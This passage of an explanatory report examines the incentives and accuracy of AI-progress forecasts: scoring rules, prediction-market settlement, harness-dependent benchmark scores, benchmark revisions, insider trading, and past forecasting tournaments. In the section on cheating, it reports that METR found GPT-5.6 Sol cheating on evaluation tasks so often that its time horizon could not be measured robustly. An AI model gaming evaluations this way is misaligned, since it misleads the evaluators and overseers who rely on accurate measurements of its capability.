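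Honesty is then a stable strategy if traders are rational, don't mind risk, start from the same beliefs, and each bring some new evidence. Their evidence must also be independent, given the true answer. AI forecasters often violate this last condition because they read the same papers and benchmark results. If ten traders raise the forecast because of the same rumour, the final trader may mistake the rumour for ten separate pieces of evidence and set a price that rewards them all.

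Srinivasan and colleagues hadn't tested the market on people and called for experiments. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) calls the design promising but raises concerns that each person may trade only once and that the final trader has enormous power. On an open website, someone could trade early and return under another name to make the final forecast.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a market in which everyone starts with the same amount of play money and a random draw decides the result. If the final price is 70%, the draw has a 70% chance of coming out Yes. The paper argues that participants could easily settle into sharing what they know in a chat and trading as though the truth would decide the result. But someone who thinks the true probability is 30% and expects a final price of 70% would still expect to profit by buying Yes at 50%. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes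 a market where people can submit evidence, with or without a bet. It considers having other participants check the evidence, but concludes that the usual guarantees of honesty don't straightforwardly apply when the same people can also trade.

| Method | What earns money | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Matching another skilled team's median | The other team works hard, and little important information is private |
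| Bayesian truth serum | Giving an answer that is more common than people predicted | A large, honest group with the same starting beliefs |
| Self-resolving market | Moving the forecast towards the final one | The same starting beliefs, independent evidence and an honest final trader |

Reciprocal scoring has the best experimental support and is the easiest to explain. It suits questions where the relevant facts are public but hard to weigh, such as how a new policy might change AI progress. None of these methods works well for learning what a few people inside a laboratory know.

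### How a forecast of a vote became a probability

Paying people to predict opinions can also confuse readers about what the answers mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave its members descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

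titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed why the two aren't the same. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The average of the two possible votes, weighted by their chances, is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

The forecaster's best answer is the average under squared error and the median under absolute error. The median here is the more likely of the two votes.

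| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 972 | 15.0 |
| 23% | 891 | 16.6 |
| 35% | 748 | 23.1 |

The panel used squared error, so she should answer 35%, whereas under absolute error she should answer 20%. She actually believes 23%, but neither rule makes that her best answer. Another panelist who expected the same votes and whose best answer was 23% would believe that rapid progress had less than a 5% chance.

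Nobody can tell from the answers how many panelists reasoned like this. The descriptions ran to more than three pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. If many others simply gave their own probability, the original interpretation may have been close to what they meant.

After discussions with titotal, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself on the grounds that it can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed. Ezra Karger, who helped develop reciprocal scoring, added that even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can provide useful information, because he still has to predict what his colleagues will say. Karger also argued that the error had little effect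 on the report's main findings, because each had other support.

titotal accepted that the rest of the report didn't depend on this question, which was one of 18. But an answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggested asking panelists directly for the chance of rapid progress, and separately how the panel would vote. The institute could then score the second answer, and readers could use the first.

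## How do changing benchmarks and insiders upset the incentives?

A panelist who predicts a vote earns nothing extra for being right about AI progress itself. Forecasters on ordinary milestone questions are in a similar position, because scoring rules and markets pay them for predicting the settlement. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that some model will be good enough to pass benchmark B before the deadline. She thinks such a model has an 85% chance of getting an official passing score in time. If no model is good enough, she still sees a 10% chance that a generous test setup gives one a passing score. The chance of Yes is then

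0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 10% = 62.5%

Under a proper scoring rule, her best answer is 62.5%, although she puts the chance of the capability at 70%. In several cases in 2026, the gap between a forecaster's best answer and her estimate for the capability could have been much wider.

### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model remembers between steps. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9%, for $19,000, with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

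Suppose a contract written months earlier paid out if any model scored at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, "according to ARC Prize". Both of Astra's scores come from ARC Prize, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses. A forecaster might have known both scores in advance, with no other model in contention. If she couldn't tell which score would count, her best forecast would still have been 50%, the same as for someone who knew nothing about AI. A spending limit could have decided the outcome by accident, since a $20,000 cap would have excluded the lower score and kept the higher one.

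Developers have their own views on which harness is fair. Before Astra's release, OpenAI objected to the official setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With a harness that retained reasoning and condensed conversations, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game. No leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

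The harness can affect a score more than the model's reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at full effort. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. A contract that settles on "credible reporting" could settle incorrectly because of this kind of mistake.

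### Cheating, errors and retired tests

METR had a different problem when it tried to measure Sol's time horizon. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness, and the estimate depended on how it treated those attempts (METR, 2026). R&D World reports the three estimates, and the last column of the table shows what each would have meant for Manifold's thresholds, which run from 6 to 50 hours.

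| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | Effect on Manifold's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | None, since earlier models had done better |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | All settle as Yes |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | All settle as Yes |

METR considered none of these figures robust. A market that settles on "the figure METR measures" could therefore have used 11.3 hours, because that follows the usual rule, or ignored Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that leaving out the cheating also discards data from some of the most informative tasks, which helps to explain the enormous range.

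Benchmarks can change after people have bet on them. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. If a model answers 36 problems correctly, it scores 84% on the new set but only 72% on the old one, so how a contract with an 80% threshold settles could depend on which version it uses. The version stopped mattering much once models scored far above the threshold. For example, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra at its launch.

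The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI no longer backs SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, and describes an audit the company released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4%, about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

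An earlier contract on a score of 90% could settle as No because the tests reject good work, or as Yes because a model has memorized the answers the tests accept. It could also settle as No if it relies on OpenAI's announcements and OpenAI stops publishing a score.

### Rewriting the benchmark B question

The original question asks whether a public model will score at least 80% on benchmark B by 31 December 2027. A safer version would add these terms:

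- **Task set:** version 1 of benchmark B, as archived on the day the question opens. Later corrections don't count.
- **Evaluator:** one named organisation, which must run the test itself. Developers' own figures don't count.
- **Harness:** the evaluator's standard harness on the opening day.
- **Cheating:** any attempt that the evaluator classifies as cheating counts as a failure.
- **Spending limit:** $30,000 for the full run.
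- **Public model:** anyone can pay to use it by the deadline.
- **Publication:** the evaluator posts the score by 31 January 2028.
- **Fallback:** if the evaluator stops testing, a named second organisation runs the archived tasks on the same terms. If neither does so, the organiser cancels the question.

These terms would have settled most of the disputes above. Only one of Astra's two scores would have counted, cheating wouldn't have helped a model like Sol, and a corrected edition wouldn't have changed the threshold. It also wouldn't have mattered if a developer lost interest, because the evaluator runs the test. But the wording can't fix a bad test. If benchmark B's tests reject correct work, as SWE-bench's did, the new question only makes it clearer that the forecaster has to predict a flawed score.

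Fixing the harness can also make the question less useful. If customers will use a model with a setup like the Provider Adapter, a regulator learns little from the Standard score about what those customers can do with it. The organiser could ask a separate question for each harness. It could also ask one question about the archived tasks and another about whichever edition is current at the deadline.

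The fallback matters even if nobody ever uses it, because cancelling a question can distort the forecast. Evaluators have more reason to retire a test when models are close to beating it. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of Yes is 70%, and expects cancellation in 30% of the cases that would have come out Yes but only 5% of the others. Her score counts only if the question survives, so her best forecast is

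(0.7 × 0.70) / (0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 63%

A second evaluator makes cancellation rarer and brings the best forecast back towards 70%.

Empiricrafting, whose sponsorship proposal called for contracts on benchmarks, sets four criteria for the contract as a whole. People must be able to check the answer (verifiability), and the data must keep appearing in the same form (stability). Traders must be unable to move the result (robustness to gaming), and enough of them must care about it (attention). The essay rejects the question of whether AI will have "caused" Cheerios sales to double, because nobody can observe the cause. Official employment figures do well on the first three criteria.

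Benchmark B now does well on verifiability, but less well on the other criteria. Its stability depends on one or two small organisations, though the essay considers a single company's voluntary disclosures worse. A developer can train a model specifically for the test, which is much easier than shifting a country's employment figures. The question is also too dull to attract many traders without a subsidy. Empiricrafting suggests ARC-AGI-3 as a subject for contracts, and its two Astra scores show that verifiability requires more than a published number.

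Someone has to decide the disputes that remain. Astral Codex Ten says that Kalshi leaves this to its staff, while Polymarket relies on votes by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their currency to the winners, so even the voters earn money by predicting each other's votes. In one case, a group of traders pushed through a Yes ruling on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal, although no final agreement existed.

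The exchange Kalshi settled a market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars using the first figure in the New York Times, and kept that result when the newspaper published a higher figure the next day. A forecaster of benchmark scores faces the same risk if the question doesn't specify whether corrections count.

### Trading on what the laboratory knows

The person who knows most about benchmark B may be an engineer who has already seen the score. In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI identified neither the employee nor the trades, but that the analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions linked to OpenAI events across 60 accounts. In the hours before the company unveiled its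 web browser, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000.

Other trades were on events close to AI milestones. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes a separate analysis by Compound AI, which also found accounts that were unusually good at predicting OpenAI's launch dates.

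A trader can time a bet well without working at the company. Anyone who searches thousands of accounts for successful bets will find some that were lucky. Others may have come from clever research. Astral Codex Ten describes a trader who raised the odds of the eventual Nobel Peace Prize winner from 4% to 73% twelve hours before the announcement. An interview, apparently with this trader, suggests that he found an unpublished draft on the Nobel website.

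Prosecutors have charged one employee of an AI developer with insider trading, but the case did not involve benchmarks. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that a software engineer used confidential Google data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made roughly $1.2 million. The bets included predictions of who would top Google's list of the year's most-searched people. The charges were still unproven in October 2026, when his lawyers were arguing that the trading took place outside the United States.

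### What the rules forbid

Suppose an engineer sees that her employer's unreleased model has scored 85% on benchmark B, and buys Yes. According to National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, this is fraud under US commodities law if she breaches a duty to the information's owner. The law doesn't forbid all trading on private information, so the developer itself could in principle bet on its own secret score, provided it didn't mislead the market or manipulate the result.

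Kalshi's rules are stricter. According to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026), they ban anyone from trading on an event if they have access to important private information about it or can influence its outcome. That covers the developer as well as the engineer, and presumably the evaluator's staff.

By October 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had brought four insider or manipulation cases over prediction markets, none about AI capabilities. They involved the Google engineer, a soldier, the president's teleprompter operator and a former congressman who bet on his own attendance at a speech. Future defendants may argue that the CFTC has no authority over some contracts, because its authority covers only events with a potential economic consequence. The release of a major AI model would probably qualify, but an obscure benchmark score might not.

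Exchanges do much of the policing. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and exceeded that number in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Kalshi searches social media and employment records for links between traders and events. The penalties can be large compared with the bets. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on markets about the videos.

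Employers have been slower. OpenAI changed its policy to ban such bets explicitly, but Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) found that few of the more than 100 companies Semafor asked had specific rules. Google declined to comment.

In June 2026, the CFTC proposed that exchanges collect each trader's occupation and employer. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* says this would help to detect insiders. On 3 December, Jarvis and Keely (2026) reported in *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules* that the agency had also proposed standards for exchanges' incentive programmes.

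Another part of the June proposal could affect which AI questions exchanges offer. *No injuries, no props* quotes the CFTC's view that a contract is more likely to harm the public interest when insight is "highly concentrated", for example among people who can't legally trade. In the week before a model's launch, knowledge of its score on benchmark B is concentrated in this way. A year earlier, nobody knows the score, and outsiders can still compete by studying the trend.

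### Do insiders make the price better?

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but should only make the price more accurate, which is what people who read it care about. If the engineer buys Yes until the price reaches 95%, a regulator who reads the price learns about the new model before the public does.

Other traders may help by copying her. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* found that, in bets on military events, large traders and automated accounts followed suspected insiders into the same positions. The suspected insiders earned an average of 132%, while the large traders and automated accounts lost 2% and 1%. But the suspected insiders' high returns are partly a result of how the researchers identified them. ACDC's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* shows that one requirement was winning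 more than 75% of their long-shot bets.

The opposing argument is that insiders discourage everyone else from doing research. The market-maker model from the no-trade discussion shows roughly how much. At a starting chance of 50%, the market maker charges 55 cents for a Yes share if 10% of traders know the answer, and 70 cents if 40% do. A researcher who studies benchmark B for a week and correctly concludes that the chance is 70% could expect to gain 15 cents a share in the first case and nothing in the second. In the second case she would stop doing the research, and readers would learn nothing from the price until an insider arrived.

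Large markets can absorb some insiders because thousands of gamblers share the losses. A market on an AI benchmark may have only a few dozen traders, so even two or three engineers could be a large share of them. The discouragement argument therefore seems stronger for thin AI markets, though no study has measured the effect there. Insiders may also trade too late to help anyone planning a year ahead. Several of the suspicious OpenAI bets came hours or days before an announcement, whereas the researcher's forecast would have been available for months.

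A sponsor that subsidises a market maker has an extra reason to keep insiders out. The market maker keeps trading even when it loses to them, but an engineer who already knows a benchmark score collects money that the sponsor meant for research. The sponsor can ban her from trading and still ask the developer for the score directly.

### People who can change the outcome

Dan Berkovitz, a former CFTC commissioner, argued in November 2026 that exchanges need limits on who can trade as well as rules against insider trading, according to The Block's *Kalshi's Quintenz says insider trading is 'just easier to see'* (2026). Someone who controls an event can decide the outcome of a bet on it without knowing anything in advance. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of Coinbase's chief executive, who ended a call with investors by reciting words that people had bet he would say, and later described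 it as trolling.

A more worrying case involved the data source. Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which was settled using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before settlement, the institute's map wrongly showed the town as captured. The market settled as Yes, the false advance disappeared from the map, and the institute dismissed a member of staff. An employee who can edit an AI leaderboard could similarly post a false result just before a market settles.

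The amount at stake can be large for one person. Take the subsidised market in which b was about $9,100, enough to pay for an hour of research. If the price of Yes stands at 90%, someone who can guarantee a No could win up to

$9,100 × ln(1/0.1) ≈ $21,000

A large developer would hardly delay a model to profit from a forecast, since a few days of lost sales would cost far more than it could win. But an employee who can delay a release until January, or someone at an evaluator who can withhold a score, might be tempted. Larger subsidies attract more research but also raise the reward for interfering.

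Developers can affect how a bet settles even when they have no stake in it. METR's post about Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams because it drew on sensitive information. Developers also decide which models the public can use. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) relays an Axios report that employees at both companies feared their most advanced internal models were too powerful to release safely. Such models would not count toward the benchmark B question, which covers only public ones.

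An organiser can measure capability more closely by setting separate deadlines for training a model and publishing its score. Forecasters could predict the highest score on benchmark B by any model that finished training by the end of 2027, using results published by the end of 2028. A short delay in publication would then make no difference. The drawbacks are that forecasters wait another year for their reward, and developers must be honest about when they finished training.

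An older market offers a model for handling conflicts of interest. In June 2010, the CFTC approved contracts on the opening-weekend takings of the film *Takers*, as the Federal Register (2026) recounts. An independent company collected the figures and had its own reasons to keep them accurate. Traders with large positions who controlled a film's release date, marketing budget or number of screens had to tell the exchange about their decisions. Studios that traded had to keep their trading separate internally, and employees who compiled the figures couldn't trade at all. Congress banned box-office futures that summer, so the safeguards were barely tested.

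For benchmark B, similar rules would bar the evaluator's staff from trading and require any developer that holds a position to disclose changes to its release plans. It would be simpler to bar developers and their employees too, as Kalshi's rules already seem to do. The market would lose some information, but outsiders would have more reason to post offers and do research.

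## How accurate have AI forecasts been under each kind of incentive?

Forecasters have answered questions about AI milestones for cash prizes, points, leaderboard rankings and per-survey fees. Enough of those questions have resolved to compare the results, but the exercises also differed in who took part, what they were asked and when.

### Early contests with cash prizes

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The two best known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems that Steinhardt's group had built, and MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four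 years, with more of it assigned to the later years, so the prize money for each 2022 question was less than $1,250. At $50 an hour, that would pay for less than 25 hours of research by all the forecasters combined.

The forecasters expected the record on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that both results fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of images altered to fool AI systems.

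According to Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), a single model, Minerva, raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50% on the day of the deadline. If its developers had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. A crowd's accuracy on one question can therefore depend on a single day. But a good range would have allowed for a sudden jump. A reader of Steinhardt's first post pointed out that scores on an older language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

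Hypermind's software may have contributed to these misses, because it limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his range for MMLU would have included the result if not for the limit. He thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway.

Steinhardt also tried paying forecasters for their time. He gave Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without Hypermind's limit. The group put the chance of a score above 50.3% at roughly 25%. AI reached that score four years early, so the group made the same underestimate despite its track record and high hourly rate.

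Metaculus had run an earlier AI tournament, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. This was probably the $50,000 contest whose first round attracted few forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had settled by June 2023. On a log score where a flat guess earns zero and higher is better, the crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 across all of Metaculus's settled questions about quantities. About 30% of the tournament forecasts did no better than the flat guess.

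The tournament crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers. These errors cancelled out when Prieto pooled all the questions, so the forecasts appeared unbiased overall. Prieto suggests that the average score may have been low because the questions were harder than usual or because the prizes failed to attract enough careful work.

A smaller group did better in late 2019 and early 2020, when Metaculus invited top forecasters and AI safety experts to answer a separate set of questions. They averaged 1.77 on the 11 settled questions about quantities. This suggests that choosing forecasters worked better than offering an open prize, but doesn't prove it, because the questions were few and covered different subjects. According to Prieto's summary, Metaculus analysed 152 settled AI questions and found that its forecasts on them were significantly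 better than chance but worse than its forecasts overall.

### Points against cash on the same benchmarks

Steinhardt's second year allows a rough comparison of rewards. By summer 2022, Metaculus users were earning points for forecasting the June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU, while Hypermind's forecasters were still competing for cash. Steinhardt also published his own forecasts and reasoning.

The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts on the same day and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecast closed about a month later, so its users had more information, but the MMLU result still fell far outside their range. Their MATH range was narrower than the others' and contained the result. Steinhardt ranked Hypermind last overall because he saw one complete miss in two questions as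 a bad sign, especially after two complete misses the year before.

Hypermind's missed MMLU forecast had a median of 72.5% in July 2022. Steinhardt wrote publicly that this seemed too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. A forecaster who read his post had a cash reason to improve the forecast and could have done so without any research.

This comparison doesn't show that money makes forecasts worse, because either of two other factors could explain the result. One person who had used Hypermind thought its traders were less informed than other forecasters. He also suspected that its charts of current scores led people who knew little to make forecasts too close to those scores.

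### Different forecasters, same rewards

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered its 169 superforecasters and experts the same rewards. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had settled. The figures below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

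| AI outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred, the two groups' averages should be compared with 50%, not 100%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's median would be too low half of the time and too high the other half, so these chances would average 50% over many questions.

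If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a one in 25 chance of giving them an average probability as low as the experts' 24.6%, and about a one in 1,000 chance of going as low as the superforecasters' 9.7%. But all four depended heavily on progress in language models. If one surprise had driven them all, those chances would be about one in four and one in ten. The results are therefore good evidence that the superforecasters expected too little progress, but much weaker evidence that the experts were badly calibrated.

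The experts' advantage was limited to AI. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. For example, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

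Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. That makes the formulas look better than they would on questions about benchmarks alone. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

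In this tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so these scores give an organiser little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. More questions will settle in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

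### Accurate benchmark forecasts without a prize

AI Digest's 2025 survey offered far less reward for accuracy. Epoch AI's account of the results mentions a leaderboard but no prize. The survey's 421 participants still made some of the most accurate benchmark forecasts reviewed here. In the table, the starting values for SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and FrontierMath include results from o3, an OpenAI model that appeared while people were still answering. The last column covers only participants who chose to give an 80% range.

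| Question for the end of 2025 | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
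| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change from the starting values would have missed by 30.

The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled in the overall median. Before o3 appeared, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and other new models might have scored higher.

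Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations participants wrote and found two likely causes. Some people thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the trend in scores. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that does well on cybersecurity tests may look dangerous and attract scrutiny. A reward for accuracy might have encouraged the first group to look up the trend, but it might not have helped the second, whose expectation about publication was plausible but wrong.

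The same theory may have affected forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it did. The questions on cybersecurity, forecast at 60%, and model autonomy, forecast at 65%, also resolved Yes. The average Brier score for the three was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

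The revenue forecast failed more clearly. It was only about half of the outcome, although the question was one year ahead and the survey provided a starting figure. That figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. But many participants also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting figure, and revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

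### Paying a panel for time and accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute pays members of its LEAP panel whether or not their forecasts are right, and adds prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the pay rates and the median time each group spent on the first three surveys.

| Group | Pay per survey | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | $167 | 44 minutes |
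| Superforecasters | $83 | 90 minutes |
| Members of the public | $8 | 29 minutes |

Superforecasters receive half as much per survey as experts and spend twice as long on it, so they earn about $56 an hour, compared with about $227 for experts. The fee may be necessary to get a busy economist to answer at all, but it doesn't determine how hard people work.

LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities and squared error for single estimates. For ranges, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and LEAP scores each one separately. At the 75th percentile, every point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds 0.75 to the penalty, and every point by which it falls short adds 0.25. If a panelist gives a benchmark score of 20% as her 75th percentile and the result is 33%, her penalty is 13 × 0.75, or 9.75. If she had said 40%, it would have been 7 × 0.25, or 1.75.

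The rule is proper. Raising the forecast by one point improves the forecaster's score by 0.75 if the outcome is higher and worsens it by 0.25 if the outcome is lower. She should therefore keep raising the forecast until she thinks a lower outcome is three times as likely as a higher one, which is her 75th percentile. The institute also awards prizes for the best written explanations and keeps the judging criteria secret so that people can't write to suit them.

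Murphy and colleagues recognise that large prizes for the top performers could still encourage extreme forecasts. Forecasters must also wait years for many of LEAP's accuracy rewards, because many of its questions resolve in 2030 or 2040.

Experts did poorly on one early result. Their median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 was 14%, but GPT-5.2 soon reached 33%. The final figure for 2026 can't be lower than 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

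The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that the best earlier models had solved one each. A score of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if only one model had been tested, but the question counts the best result from many. The reader also noted that the earlier leaders had solved different problems, three in total, so GPT-5.2 had added only two to the number AI could already solve.

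LEAP's experts were probably too cautious on FrontierMath as well. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Astra has scored 98% on the harder fourth tier, so AI has very likely passed 75% on the first three already.

The panel's forecasts that METR's 80% time horizon will reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026 can't be scored yet. The measured horizon may depend on how METR treats cheating, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

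### Did the ranges contain the outcomes?

In AI Digest's survey, an average of 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained the outcome, almost exactly the stated 80%. This is encouraging, but five questions from one year can't establish good calibration, however many people answer them. If everyone had given the same range on a question, they would all have been right or all wrong. Fewer than half of the people who answered each benchmark question gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The OSWorld figure may rest on a result of 66.3% that Epoch AI later corrected.

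Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the outcome. Most participants had experience with AI, and their ranges worked well for the benchmarks they followed closely, but they were overconfident about revenue, where they had less data.

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament seem to have set the upper ends of their ranges too low. If forecasters are calibrated, only 5% of outcomes should land above their 95th percentiles. In 2023, before the 2024 benchmark scores were known, Steinhardt used Metaculus's newer forecasts to estimate the chance that the scores would exceed the tournament forecasters' 95th percentiles. The estimates were 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the experts.

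The experts' forecasts were sharper than the superforecasters', with a smaller gap between the median and the 95th percentile. They still looked better calibrated, because their ranges were centred on higher scores. The superforecasters could have improved their calibration by widening their ranges, but moving them upwards would have done so without making them less sharp.

Ranges can also err in the other direction. When forecasts in the Metaculus tournament were too optimistic, more than half of the outcomes fell below the 10th percentile. With calibrated ranges, only a fifth would have. Prieto also checked whether papers published just before the deadline had upset otherwise good forecasts, and found no such case among the largest errors.

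A panel can improve its ranges by combining them. Across LEAP's questions about quantities, Murphy and colleagues found that individuals' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation in what experts thought could happen, and disagreement between panelists for the other 51%. The combined range is therefore roughly 40% wider than a typical panelist's.

### How much can pay explain?

The next table puts the main exercises side by side.

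| Exercise | Participants | Reward | Time ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | Professional forecasters | Cash for accuracy | About 10 months | MATH: forecast 12.7%, actual 50.3% |
| Metaculus AI tournament | Site users | Cash prizes | Mostly under 1 year to about 2 years | Benchmark scores too low, computing power too high |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Site users | Points | About 11 months | Close on both MATH and MMLU |
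| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Money for accuracy, persuasion and predicting others | 2 to 3 years | Gave four AI outcomes an average chance of 9.7% |
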